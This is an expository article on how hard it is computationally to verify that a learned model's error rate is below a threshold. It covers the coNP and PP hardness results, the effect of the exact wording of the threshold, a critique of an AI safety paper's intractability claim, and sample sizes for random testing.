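# The computational complexity of verifying that a learned model's error rate is below a threshold

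## The question and the complexity classes needed to answer it

A learned model, such as an image classifier, spam filter or language model, is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Training alone does not guarantee how often the model will err, so someone who wants to rely on it may set a limit, say one wrong output in a million, and look for evidence that the model stays under it. Given the model, the limit and a rule for recognising errors, how much computation does it take to establish that the model's error rate is below the limit? This question belongs to computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require.

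### The error rate and three questions about it

A model $M$ reads an input $x$ of $n$ bits, which can encode text, pictures or sensor readings, and produces an output $M(x)$. An error checker is an efficient procedure $C$ that takes the input and the output and returns 1 if the output is an error and 0 if it is not. For a model that sorts lists of numbers, the checker only has to confirm that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. Nobody has such a procedure for a model that gives legal advice, so the complexity question can't yet be posed for that model.

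The error rate is the probability that the output is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{err}(M) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,C(x, M(x)) = 1\,].$$

If $D$ is uniform, so that all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely, the error rate is the number of inputs the model gets wrong divided by $2^n$. Real inputs are rarely uniform (a spam filter receives emails that people send, not random bits), and a model can have very different error rates under two distributions. But the uniform case makes the arithmetic simpler and still includes most of the difficulty.

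The threshold, ε, is the largest error rate the user will accept. There are three ways to ask whether a model meets it:

- The zero-error question: does the model err on no input at all?
- The exact-threshold question: is the error rate at most ε, however close to ε it lies?
- The gap question: is the error rate clearly below or clearly above ε? Here the user also picks a slack γ. The answer has to be "yes" if the rate is at most ε − γ and "no" if it is at least ε + γ. In between, either answer will do.

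Suppose the model reads 30 bits, which makes 1,073,741,824 possible inputs, and ε is one in a million. A single bad input is enough for the model to fail the zero-error question. On the exact-threshold question, a model with 1,073 bad inputs passes and a model with 1,074 fails, so the answer can depend on one input in about a billion. With a slack of half of ε, the gap question requires a "yes" for up to 536 bad inputs and a "no" for 1,611 or more. Either answer is acceptable between those limits, so a method doesn't have to distinguish 1,073 from 1,074.

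Most of the confusion about how hard verification is comes from mixing these questions. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) describes neural network verification as deciding whether, for all inputs in a given set, the network's output lies in a given set of allowed values. This is a zero-error question, and the hardness results the paper lists for it do not carry over to the gap question, which random testing can often settle quickly.

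The score on a test set is yet another quantity, the share of examples with known answers that the model gets wrong. If a developer has 10,000 such examples, computing the score takes 10,000 evaluations, no matter how many inputs are possible. A model can get all of them right and still be wrong on every other input. With 100 input bits, 10,000 examples are about one in $10^{26}$ of the possible inputs. What anyone can infer from them about the error rate depends on how the developer picked them.

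### The cost of trying everything

One way to answer all three questions is to run the model on every input, apply the checker, and count the errors. At a billion evaluations a second, an optimistic rate for a large network, this would take the following times.

| Input bits | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 billion | about 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | about 18 minutes |
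| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | about 13 days |
| 60 | 1.15 quintillion | about 37 years |
| 100 | $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ | about 40 trillion years |

Each extra input bit doubles the work of exhaustive checking, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits. A black-and-white image of only 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 bits. Exhaustive checking is therefore practical for small controllers and logic circuits but for almost nothing else. The theoretical question is whether a method that examines the model's internal structure, instead of only running the model, can avoid this doubling.

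### Fast, checkable and refutable: P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists measure a method's running time as a function of the size of its input. Here, the input to the verification method is the description of the model, the checker and the threshold. A network with 100 input bits and a few thousand weights has a short description, even though it can receive $2^{100}$ different inputs.

A method runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of size $n$, it takes at most about $n^k$ steps for some fixed $k$. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like $2^n$. At $n = 100$, $n^2$ is 10,000, while $2^n$ is a number with 31 digits. P is the class of yes/no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether the determinant of a matrix is zero, which Gaussian elimination does in polynomial time.

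NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Anyone given a list of 300 such users can confirm it by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

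In coNP, "no" answers rather than "yes" answers have short proofs. One example is deciding whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables, since a single setting that makes it false proves that the answer is "no".

The question of whether a model makes no errors is in coNP because a "no" answer has a short proof, namely an $n$-bit input on which the model is wrong. Anyone can verify this counterexample by running the model and the checker once each. A "yes" answer is a claim about all $2^n$ inputs, so no single input can prove it. Some models do have short proofs of correctness. For example, if all the weights in a network's final layer are zero, its output is constant and there is little left to check. But nobody knows a form of proof that stays short for every error-free model, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists, because it would give every problem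 in coNP short proofs of "yes" and so make NP and coNP equal.

That last step depends on reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Given a reduction, a fast method for B gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The definitions of coNP-hard and coNP-complete are the same, with coNP in place of NP.

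The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. An instance is an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three variables or negated variables, and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Tens of thousands of other problems, such as finding a group of mutual friends or colouring a map with three colours, reduce to 3-SAT and 3-SAT reduces to them, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

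### Counting and chance: #P, PP and BPP

When the threshold ε is above zero, one counterexample is usually not enough to prove that the error rate exceeds it. For a model with 100 input bits and ε at one in a million, proving a "no" directly would mean listing more than $10^{24}$ inputs the model gets wrong. The natural complexity classes for this problem are therefore those based on counting.

#P is the class of problems of counting solutions, for instance how many settings of the variables satisfy a formula. Counting a model's bad inputs is a problem of this kind. It can be much harder than finding out whether there are any. When every clause has at most two variables, a polynomial-time method decides whether a formula is satisfiable, yet counting the satisfying settings of such formulas is already as hard as any problem in #P, as Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related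 Problems) in Polynomial Time*, recall from work by Leslie Valiant.

Nobody has proved that #P problems lack polynomial-time methods. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which means that computing the permanent of a matrix by adding and multiplying its entries takes more than polynomially many operations. The permanent is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, and it is as hard to compute as any #P problem. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the general question about #P is still open, because an ordinary program can do more with the bits of a number than add and multiply.

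PP is the yes/no version of counting, where the task is to decide whether a count passes a threshold, such as half of the total. The standard example is Majority-SAT, deciding whether at least half of all settings satisfy a formula. These yes/no questions are as powerful as full counting. The number of satisfying settings lies between 0 and $2^n$, so a fast method for deciding whether it is at least $s$, for any $s$, could be used to find it exactly by halving the range about $n$ times. The exact-threshold question belongs to this class.

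BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of problems that a polynomial-time method can solve using random choices, giving the right answer with probability at least two thirds on every input. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes the chance of a mistake arbitrarily small. For example, a BPP method can check whether two long algebraic expressions are equal by plugging in random numbers. PP can also be defined by random choices, and differs only in the margin. A PP method must answer "yes" with probability above one half exactly when "yes" is correct, but the excess can be as small as one part in $2^n$, which no feasible number of repetitions can detect. The gap question differs from the exact-threshold question in much the same way.

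Asking whether an error rate is "at most" a threshold instead of "below" it can change the complexity of the question. An example comes from Majority-SAT, which asks whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. The problem is PP-complete for general formulas. Akmal and Williams document "significant confusion in the literature" about formulas with short clauses, for which several papers had asserted that the problem was intractable while others noted that its complexity was unknown. They gave a linear-time algorithm for clauses of at most $k$ variables, for any fixed $k$. They also showed that if "at least half" is replaced with "more than half", the problem is NP-complete for every fixed $k \geq 4$. If the satisfying assignments of such a formula are exactly the inputs a model gets wrong, then checking whether the error rate is below one half takes linear time, but checking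 whether it is at most one half is coNP-complete.

### What "hard" means

A coNP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, because such an algorithm would also solve the complementary NP-complete problem if its "yes" and "no" answers were swapped. A hardness theorem for a verification problem usually proves only this. It means that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm keeps its running time within a polynomial on every model as models get larger. It does not give a running time for any particular network, and many networks, perhaps all the ones people care about, could still be easy to verify. Fortnow makes the same point about the general case, that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers "work just fine" on practical problems. P could also equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

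The condition "unless P = NP" is still needed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described P versus NP as an open question on 3 December 2026, after a year in which AI systems settled several famous related problems. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ but disagree about when a proof will come. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post about that November's results, Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow, writing on the Computational Complexity blog eight days later, also believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

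Older papers on verification rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP that was refuted in 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced ETH in 1999. It states that 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables, meaning at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case for some constant $c > 0$. ETH would have ruled out every subexponential running time for 3-SAT, whereas P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial time, so researchers could use ETH to state how slow a method had to be.

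OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published another the next day. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since given an elementary proof in 18 pages, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm decides 3-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in time that grows roughly like

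$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, so ETH is false. The running time is still far from polynomial, and as Cook noted in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), the status of P versus NP has not changed.

The algorithm is also no help in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the original paper's parameters that the algorithm remains an exhaustive search until a formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The speed-up does not extend to all of NP either, because translating other problems into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

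The refutation of ETH affects only those hardness results for verification that assume ETH. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a single layer of a neural network always maps different inputs to different outputs is coNP-complete, and that under ETH it takes time exponential in the size of the layer. The coNP-completeness proof does not use ETH, so that result still holds. The problem may still take exponential time, but proving this now requires a different argument.

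## From zero errors to a threshold: what is coNP-complete and what is harder

The zero-error question is coNP-complete for any family of models that can compute arbitrary Boolean formulas. It belongs to coNP because a single counterexample proves that the answer is no. Completeness also requires showing that the question is coNP-hard.

### Turning a formula into a model

A tautology is a formula, such as "a OR NOT a", that is true for every setting of its variables. Deciding whether a formula φ is a tautology is coNP-complete, because φ is a tautology exactly when NOT φ has no satisfying setting, and deciding whether a formula has a satisfying setting is NP-complete.

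We can reduce tautology checking to the zero-error question by turning a formula φ with $n$ variables into a model $M_\varphi$. The model reads $n$ bits as the values of the variables and outputs 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The error checker reports an error exactly when the output is 0, so the model errs on the inputs that make φ false. It therefore has no errors if and only if φ is a tautology. Building the model takes little more than copying the formula.

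With the formula (a AND b) OR NOT a, the model has two input bits and four possible inputs:

| a | b | a AND b | NOT a | Model's output | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The formula fails at a = 1, b = 0, so that input is the counterexample and the error rate is 1/4. Adding "OR NOT b" to the formula fixes the third row and makes the model error-free.

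Nobody would train a model like this. The reduction shows only that a method that is fast on every model in the family would also be fast on these, and could therefore quickly decide whether a formula is a tautology. The difficulty can also lie in the rule for recognising errors, so simplifying the model doesn't help if that rule can still be arbitrarily complicated. For example, a model that outputs 0 on every input errs on the same inputs as $M_\varphi$ if the checker evaluates φ on the input and reports an error when φ is false.

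### Allowing a limited number of errors

If the user accepts an error rate of up to $\varepsilon$ on uniformly distributed $n$-bit inputs, the model can have up to $K = \lfloor \varepsilon \cdot 2^n \rfloor$ bad inputs. The exact-threshold question is whether it has at most $K$.

A list of $K + 1$ different counterexamples proves that the answer is "no". If the model reads 100 bits and $K$ is 1,000, the list contains 1,001 inputs and takes up about 12.5 kilobytes. Anyone can verify it by running the model and the checker on each input and confirming that no input appears twice. As long as $K$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, the list stays short and the question stays in coNP.

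Allowing up to 1,000 bad inputs doesn't make the question easier in the worst case. If we add ten input bits that the model $M_\varphi$ ignores, every setting that makes φ false corresponds to 1,024 bad inputs, one for each value of the ignored bits. The model then has either no bad inputs or at least 1,024, so it has at most 1,000 exactly when φ is a tautology. The question is still coNP-complete, and the same construction works for any polynomial $K$.

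When ε is a fixed number such as one in a million, $K$ doubles with every extra input bit, and the list soon becomes too long to write down. The question could still be in coNP, because there may be shorter proofs that an error rate is too high. For example, if a model errs whenever its first input bit is 1, a short argument from its code could prove that its error rate is at least one half. The question is in coNP only if every model that exceeds the threshold has a short proof that it does.

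### The exact-threshold question is PP-complete

The exact-threshold question does belong to PP, because a fast randomised method answers "yes" with probability above one half exactly when "yes" is correct. The method starts by flipping a fair coin. On heads, it draws a random input and answers "yes" if the model gets that input right. On tails, it draws a random number between 0 and $2^n - 1$ and answers "yes" if the number is at most $K$. If the model has $B$ bad inputs, the probability of a "yes" is

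$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2^n - B}{2^n} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{K+1}{2^n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{K + 1 - B}{2^{n+1}},$$

which is above one half exactly when $B \leq K$. The excess can be as small as $2^{-(n+1)}$, so the method is worthless as a practical test, but PP requires no larger margin.

The argument doesn't depend much on the inputs being uniform. If a program generates the inputs from random bits, we can treat those bits as the input.

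The threshold ε = 1/2 shows hardness. The model $M_\varphi$ has an error rate of at most 1/2 exactly when at least half of all settings satisfy φ, and deciding whether they do is the Majority-SAT problem. John Gill and Janos Simon introduced PP in the mid-1970s and proved this problem PP-complete, as Akmal and Williams recount.

Smaller thresholds are no easier. We can add 19 extra input bits to $M_\varphi$ and make the model err only if all 19 are 0 and φ is false. This divides the error rate by $2^{19}$, so "at most one half" becomes "at most $2^{-20}$", or one in 1,048,576. To get a threshold of exactly one in a million, we also make the model err on a suitable fixed number of the inputs whose extra bits are not all 0. This method shows that the exact-threshold question is PP-complete for every fixed ε strictly between 0 and 1.

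### One input more or less

A simpler construction, also at ε = 1/2, shows where the difficulty comes from. Build a model with $n + 1$ input bits, one of which acts as a switch. When the switch is 1, the model always errs. When it is 0, the model errs exactly where φ is false. If φ is false for $B$ settings, then

$$\mathrm{err} = \frac{2^n + B}{2^{n+1}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{B}{2^{n+1}}.$$

For a tautology the error rate is exactly one half, and the model passes. For any other formula the model fails, but the error rate may exceed one half by as little as $2^{-(n+1)}$. The formula (a AND b) OR NOT a gives a model with eight inputs, five of them bad, and an error rate of 5/8. A formula with 100 variables that is false for a single setting gives an error rate of one half plus about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. It is easy to tell that this model is wrong about half the time, but hard to determine whether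 more than half of its inputs are bad.

A small change to the model shows that the exact-threshold question is also NP-hard. If the model errs on exactly one input when the switch is 1, and behaves as before when the switch is 0, it has $B + 1$ bad inputs out of $2^{n+1}$. Its error rate is then at most one half exactly when $B < 2^n$, that is, when at least one setting satisfies φ. So a method for the exact-threshold question can decide satisfiability as well as tautology. If the question were in coNP, satisfiability would be too, and NP would equal coNP.

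### Toda's theorem

A theorem that Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 gives stronger evidence that the exact-threshold question lies outside coNP. The theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that begins with NP and coNP.

A problem in NP has the form "is there a $y$ such that...", followed by a condition that is quick to check. A problem in coNP has the form "is it true for all $y$ that...", followed by the same kind of condition. The next level combines the two, as in "is there a network with at most 1,000 weights that gives the same outputs as this larger network on every input?" A proposed small network isn't a proof that anyone can check quickly, because comparing the two networks on every input is itself a coNP question. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for all" adds another level. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems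 that the levels below it do not.

Toda proved that a polynomial-time program could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy if it could get instant answers to questions in PP. Since the exact-threshold question is PP-complete, instant answers to that question would be enough.

Suppose the exact-threshold question were in coNP. Then every model with too many bad inputs would have a short proof that it fails. Every model that passes would also have a short proof, because "at most $K$ bad inputs" means "more than $2^n - K - 1$ good inputs", which is a failed exact-threshold test for the same model with the checker's verdicts reversed. A program that used many answers to exact-threshold questions could attach a short proof to each answer, and the whole record would be a short proof of the program's final result. By Toda's theorem, every problem in the hierarchy would then have short proofs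 of this kind, so the hierarchy would collapse to NP.

The switch-bit argument already gives NP = coNP, which is enough to cause this collapse. By Toda's theorem, placing the exact-threshold question at any higher level would also be surprising, because the hierarchy would then stop growing just above that level. So theorists don't expect a general form of proof that an error rate exceeds ε, even one that allows a few rounds of "there is" and "for all".

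### Yao's theorem and the claim about one error in a million

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) reuses the tautology reduction as part of a wider AI safety argument that capable systems are intractable to verify. Its theorem concerns policies (models that map inputs to actions) that can simulate any formula on $m$ variables. It states that checking whether such a policy's error rate is at most ε is coNP-complete for any ε below $2^{-m}$.

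The proof has the two halves described above, with "unsafe" in place of "error". For membership, Yao uses a single unsafe input as the proof of a "no" answer. This works only because ε is below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of input bits, so one unsafe input is enough to put the error rate above the threshold. For hardness, the policy acts safely where the formula is true and unsafely where it is false. Its error rate is therefore 0 for a tautology and at least $2^{-m}$ otherwise, and any ε between these values separates the two cases.

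The theorem is correct, but its threshold allows no errors. An error rate on $m$ uniform bits is always a multiple of $2^{-m}$, so it is below $2^{-m}$ only if it is zero. A second theorem in the paper is meant to extend the result to thresholds above zero, but its proof sets ε to half of $2^{-k}$ for a formula with $k$ variables. Yao notes there that ε must be smaller than the smallest nonzero error rate a policy can have, so the second theorem also covers only the zero-error case.

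The plain-language summary in version 1 of the paper goes much further. It describes checking an error rate against "any practical safety threshold", such as less than one error in a million, as coNP-complete. Another passage makes the same claim for "any non-trivial threshold". The discussion section places a tolerance of $10^{-9}$, as in aviation or medicine, "squarely within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system".

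The theorem applies only when ε is below $2^{-m}$, or equivalently when the number of possible inputs, $2^m$, is below $1/\varepsilon$. For a fixed threshold, it therefore covers only models with few enough possible inputs to try them all.

| Threshold ε | Most input bits the theorem covers | Possible inputs | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 19 | 524,288 | half a millisecond |
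| One in a billion | 29 | 537 million | half a second |
| One in a trillion | 39 | 550 billion | 9 minutes |
| One in $10^{15}$ | 49 | 563 trillion | 6.5 days |

At a threshold of $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the theorem covers at most 29 input bits, which give about 537 million possible inputs. A network that handles only a thousand inputs a second could be tested on all of them in about six days. The number of evaluations stays below $1/\varepsilon$ however large the network is, so for fixed $\varepsilon$ the cases the theorem covers can be solved in polynomial time.

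The theorem also depends on complexity in the opposite way from what the paper's claim requires. As $m$ grows, $2^{-m}$ shrinks, so making a system more complex moves a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ out of the theorem's range. For a model with 100 input bits, the theorem requires a threshold below $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Adding input bits that the model ignores allows somewhat higher thresholds for a given input length, but the claim still doesn't follow, because at $10^{-9}$ the formula inside the model can have at most 29 variables.

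Yao also states in the abstract that verification "requires exponential time". The coNP-completeness proof doesn't establish that.

### What remains hard at a fixed threshold

Models with more than 29 input bits are formally even harder to check at $10^{-9}$. The exact-threshold question at any fixed ε is PP-complete, so the class given in Yao's summary is, if anything, too low. But in the hard cases produced by the switch-bit construction, a model that fails may differ from one that passes on a single input, which with 100 variables changes the error rate by about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Few users who would accept a model at exactly ε would care about a difference of that size.

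Unless every problem in NP can be solved in randomised polynomial time, any proof that the exact-threshold question is hard at a fixed ε must use some models whose error rates are less than $1/n^3$ away from ε. The same holds with any other polynomial in place of $n^3$. Suppose a reduction from satisfiability always gave models whose error rates were at least $1/n^3$ above or below ε. Random testing could determine which side of ε each error rate was on in polynomial time, because this is the gap question with a reasonable slack. The reduction followed by random testing would then solve every problem in NP in randomised polynomial time. This would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its second level, which hardly any theorists expect.

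*The Alignment Trap* also tries to derive hardness from cryptography, but the attempt fails for a related reason. The construction uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. The policy behaves catastrophically whenever the first bit of the function's output is 1, which Yao notes is about half of all inputs. Yao then asserts in the proof that finding such an input takes exponential effort. But at that rate, ten random inputs would all miss the catastrophe with a probability of only about one in a thousand. Random tests are likely to miss the bad behaviour only if very few inputs trigger it, and the error rate would then be tiny.

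### When the errors have a simple form

The hardness proofs so far allow the formula inside the model to be arbitrary. Suppose instead that the model errs exactly when its input satisfies a list of clauses, each an OR of at most $k$ input bits or negated input bits. The linear-time algorithm of Akmal and Williams works for any fixed fraction, not only one half, so it can decide whether such a model's error rate is below one in a million. Earlier methods took exponential time.

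Formulas with two variables per clause show how this is possible. A random setting satisfies a two-variable clause with probability 3/4. Clauses that share no variables are satisfied independently, so $t$ such clauses all hold with probability $(3/4)^t$. The algorithm goes through the formula and collects clauses that share no variables with the ones it already has. To compare the fraction of satisfying settings with one half, it can stop at three clauses, because $(3/4)^3$ is about 0.42 and the remaining clauses can only reduce the fraction.

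If it finds at most two clauses, they contain at most four variables, and every other clause shares a variable with them. There are at most nine ways to set these variables that satisfy both clauses. Each one leaves a formula in which every clause has at most one variable, and counting the solutions of such a formula is trivial. Adding up these counts gives the exact number of satisfying settings.

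For a threshold of one in a million, the algorithm needs 49 separate clauses before it can stop, since $(3/4)^{49}$ is about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. A list of 49 such clauses is a short proof that the error rate is low enough, and models of the general kind may have no such short proof. If the formula has only 48 of these clauses, the algorithm may have to try as many as $3^{48}$ settings, or about $8 \times 10^{22}$. The running time is still linear in the length of the formula, because the maximum number of settings depends only on the threshold.

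Setting a few variables in a formula with three variables per clause can leave a formula with two variables per clause, and counting the solutions of such a formula is as hard as any problem in #P. Akmal and Williams get around this by looking for large groups of clauses that share a variable but otherwise have nothing in common. For a threshold of one half, their algorithm either finds that at least half of the settings satisfy the formula, finds that the fraction is below some fixed number smaller than one half, or counts the solutions exactly. So if the fraction is just under one half, the algorithm gives the exact count. The hidden constant in the running time is above $10^{118}$ in their analysis, which they describe as "extremely loose", so the result is about what is possible in principle.

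Tantau (2022) generalised the short proofs in *On the Satisfaction Probabilities of k-CNF Formulas*. If the fraction of settings that satisfy a formula is below $p$, then some subset of its clauses is enough to bring the fraction below $p$, and the size of that subset depends only on $p$ and the clause length $k$. When the satisfying settings are the model's errors, every model with an error rate below the threshold therefore has a proof of bounded size, however many input bits the model reads.

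The wording of the threshold still matters, as it did at one half. Take a 3-SAT formula $F$, add one new variable $z$ to every clause, and add 19 further clauses that each consist of a single new variable. If a fraction $p$ of all settings satisfy $F$, then the fraction that satisfy the new formula is

$$2^{-19}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2}\right) = 2^{-20}(1 + p).$$

This fraction is at most $2^{-20}$ only if $F$ has no solution. If the satisfying settings are the errors, deciding whether the error rate is at most $2^{-20}$ is therefore coNP-complete, while deciding whether it is below $2^{-20}$ takes linear time. For every clause length and threshold $p$, Tantau classified the problem of deciding whether the fraction of satisfying settings is above $p$. Each of these problems is either NP-complete or in one of two classes inside P, so none is PP-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy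 collapses.

The difficulty also depends on whether the short clauses describe the errors or the correct inputs. Suppose the model is right exactly when all the clauses hold. Violating a single three-variable clause then causes an error, and one eighth of all inputs violate each clause that can fail, so the error rate is either zero or at least 1/8. Checking a threshold of one in a million takes almost no computation, because the model passes only if none of its clauses can fail.

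### One long clause

Akmal and Williams also found that adding a single long clause can make the problem PP-complete again. Their proof starts from a result of Bailey, Dalmau and Kolaitis that deciding whether a formula $F$ with $n$ variables and three-variable clauses has at least $2^{n-t}$ solutions is PP-complete when $t$ is part of the input and can grow with $n$. The linear-time algorithm doesn't apply here because the threshold, $2^{-t}$, isn't fixed.

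The reduction turns this tiny threshold into one half. It adds a switch variable $x$ to every clause of $F$, and then adds one long clause, "NOT $x$ OR $y_1$ OR ... OR $y_t$", with $t$ new variables:

- When $x$ is false, the long clause holds automatically, and the other clauses hold exactly when $F$ does.
- When $x$ is true, the clauses from $F$ all hold automatically, and the long clause fails only if every $y$ is false, which happens for one setting in $2^t$.

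If $\#F$ is the number of solutions of $F$, the fraction of settings that satisfy the new formula is

$$\frac{\#F}{2^{n+1}} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2^{t+1}},$$

and this is at least one half exactly when $\#F$ is at least $2^{n-t}$. The long clause is there to supply the amount $1/2 - 1/2^{t+1}$, which is slightly less than one half. Short clauses can't do this job. Any formula that contains a clause of at most $k$ variables is false for at least one setting in $2^k$, so its fraction of satisfying settings can't come arbitrarily close to 1.

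The effect of the long clause depends on the maximum length of the other clauses. If that maximum is four variables or more, deciding whether at least half of all settings satisfy the formula becomes PP-complete. If it is three, the problem is NP-hard. If it is two, the problem stays in P, even if the number of long clauses grows logarithmically with the number of variables.

So a complexity result about error rates holds for a particular form of model and checker, and a small change in the form can move the problem from linear time to PP-complete. Rewriting an arbitrary model as a formula with short clauses does not avoid this hardness. A standard translation turns any logic circuit into a formula with three variables per clause and the same number of solutions, but it adds roughly one variable per gate. For a circuit with 100 input bits and 5,000 gates, a threshold of half the inputs becomes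 about $2^{-5001}$ of the settings of the new formula. When the threshold shrinks like this as the circuit grows, counting is still PP-complete, even if every clause is short.

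## What random testing can establish

A tester can usually answer the gap question by running the model on random inputs and counting the errors. The number of tests needed depends on the threshold, the slack and how sure the user wants to be, but not on the number of possible inputs.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a model's true error rate is exactly ε. A tester draws $N$ inputs independently from the distribution $D$ and applies the error checker to each output. Each test passes with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. A model with a higher error rate is even less likely to get through. If the tester accepts a risk δ of approving a model whose error rate is ε or more, $N$ has to be large enough that

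$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \leq \delta.$$

Taking logarithms and using the fact that $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is almost equal to ε when ε is small gives

$$N \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

At 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε tests without a failure.

| Threshold ε | Failure-free tests needed at 95% confidence | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
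| One in a thousand | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 50 minutes |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 35 days |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many tests, but dividing the threshold ε by ten takes ten times as many.

The 95% means that a model with an error rate of ε or more passes the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a model that passed has a 95% chance of having an error rate below ε. If a company tests 1,000 models whose error rates are all just above the threshold, about 50 will pass, and all of those approvals will be mistakes.

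### When some tests fail

A test that allows no failures rejects many good models. Suppose the threshold is one error in a million and the test runs 3 million cases, enough for 95% confidence if none fail. A model with an error rate of one in two million, half the threshold, passes only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its error rate would have to be about 1/58 of the threshold. A tester who expects a few failures can plan a longer test that allows for them.

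| Failures allowed | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Planning for no failures, seeing one, and then continuing to 4.7 million tests gives the model a second chance to pass, which raises the pass rate of a model exactly at the threshold from 5% to 7.6%. Repairing the model after a failure and then resuming the count is worse, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

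The gap question takes about 12 million tests at this threshold if the slack is half of ε. The answer has to be "yes" at an error rate of 0.5 in a million, which gives 6 expected failures, and "no" at 1.5 in a million, which gives 18. If the tester answers "yes" for up to 10 failures, it is wrong about 4% of the time at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one. For the 30-bit model described earlier, which has about a billion possible inputs, this saves roughly 99% of the work of exhaustive checking. A model with 100 input bits needs the same number of tests.

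When errors are common, the user often wants an estimate with a margin rather than a verdict. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 covers this case. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of failures in $N$ tests and $p$ is the true error rate, then

$$\Pr[\,|\hat{p} - p| \geq \gamma\,] \leq 2e^{-2N\gamma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\gamma^2}$$

tests are enough for a margin of γ. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests, whatever the error rate is. Because the formula has to work for every error rate, it is very wasteful for small ones. With a margin of half of one in a million it asks for 7.4 trillion tests, when 12 million are enough to answer the gap question.

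*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolbox for testing neural networks by sampling. One example tests, with 99.9% confidence, whether the output of a small network stays inside a given region with probability at least 0.999. A bound with the same form as Hoeffding's requires 3,800,452 samples for a margin of 0.001, while a second bound, which only establishes that the region is large enough, requires 12,510. The larger sample also approximates the whole distribution of the output's distance from the region's edge.

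### Why this is compatible with hardness

The exact-threshold question is PP-complete even at ε = 1/2. Random testing can estimate an error rate near one half to within a percentage point using 18,400 tests, but these tests don't settle the cases that make the exact-threshold question hard. For example, if a single bad input puts the error rate of a switch-bit model with 100 variables above one half, Hoeffding's formula gives a sample size of more than $10^{61}$ tests to detect the excess.

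Passing random tests does not show that a model is error-free. If a model with 100 input bits errs on a single input, 3 billion random tests have about two chances in $10^{21}$ of including that input. The tester will almost certainly approve the model at a threshold of one in a billion, which is correct because the model's error rate is only $2^{-100}$.

Random testing also gives up certainty, since a bad model can pass by chance. Accepting that risk would not make the hard problems easy without the slack, which gives the sampling method the margin that BPP requires and PP does not.

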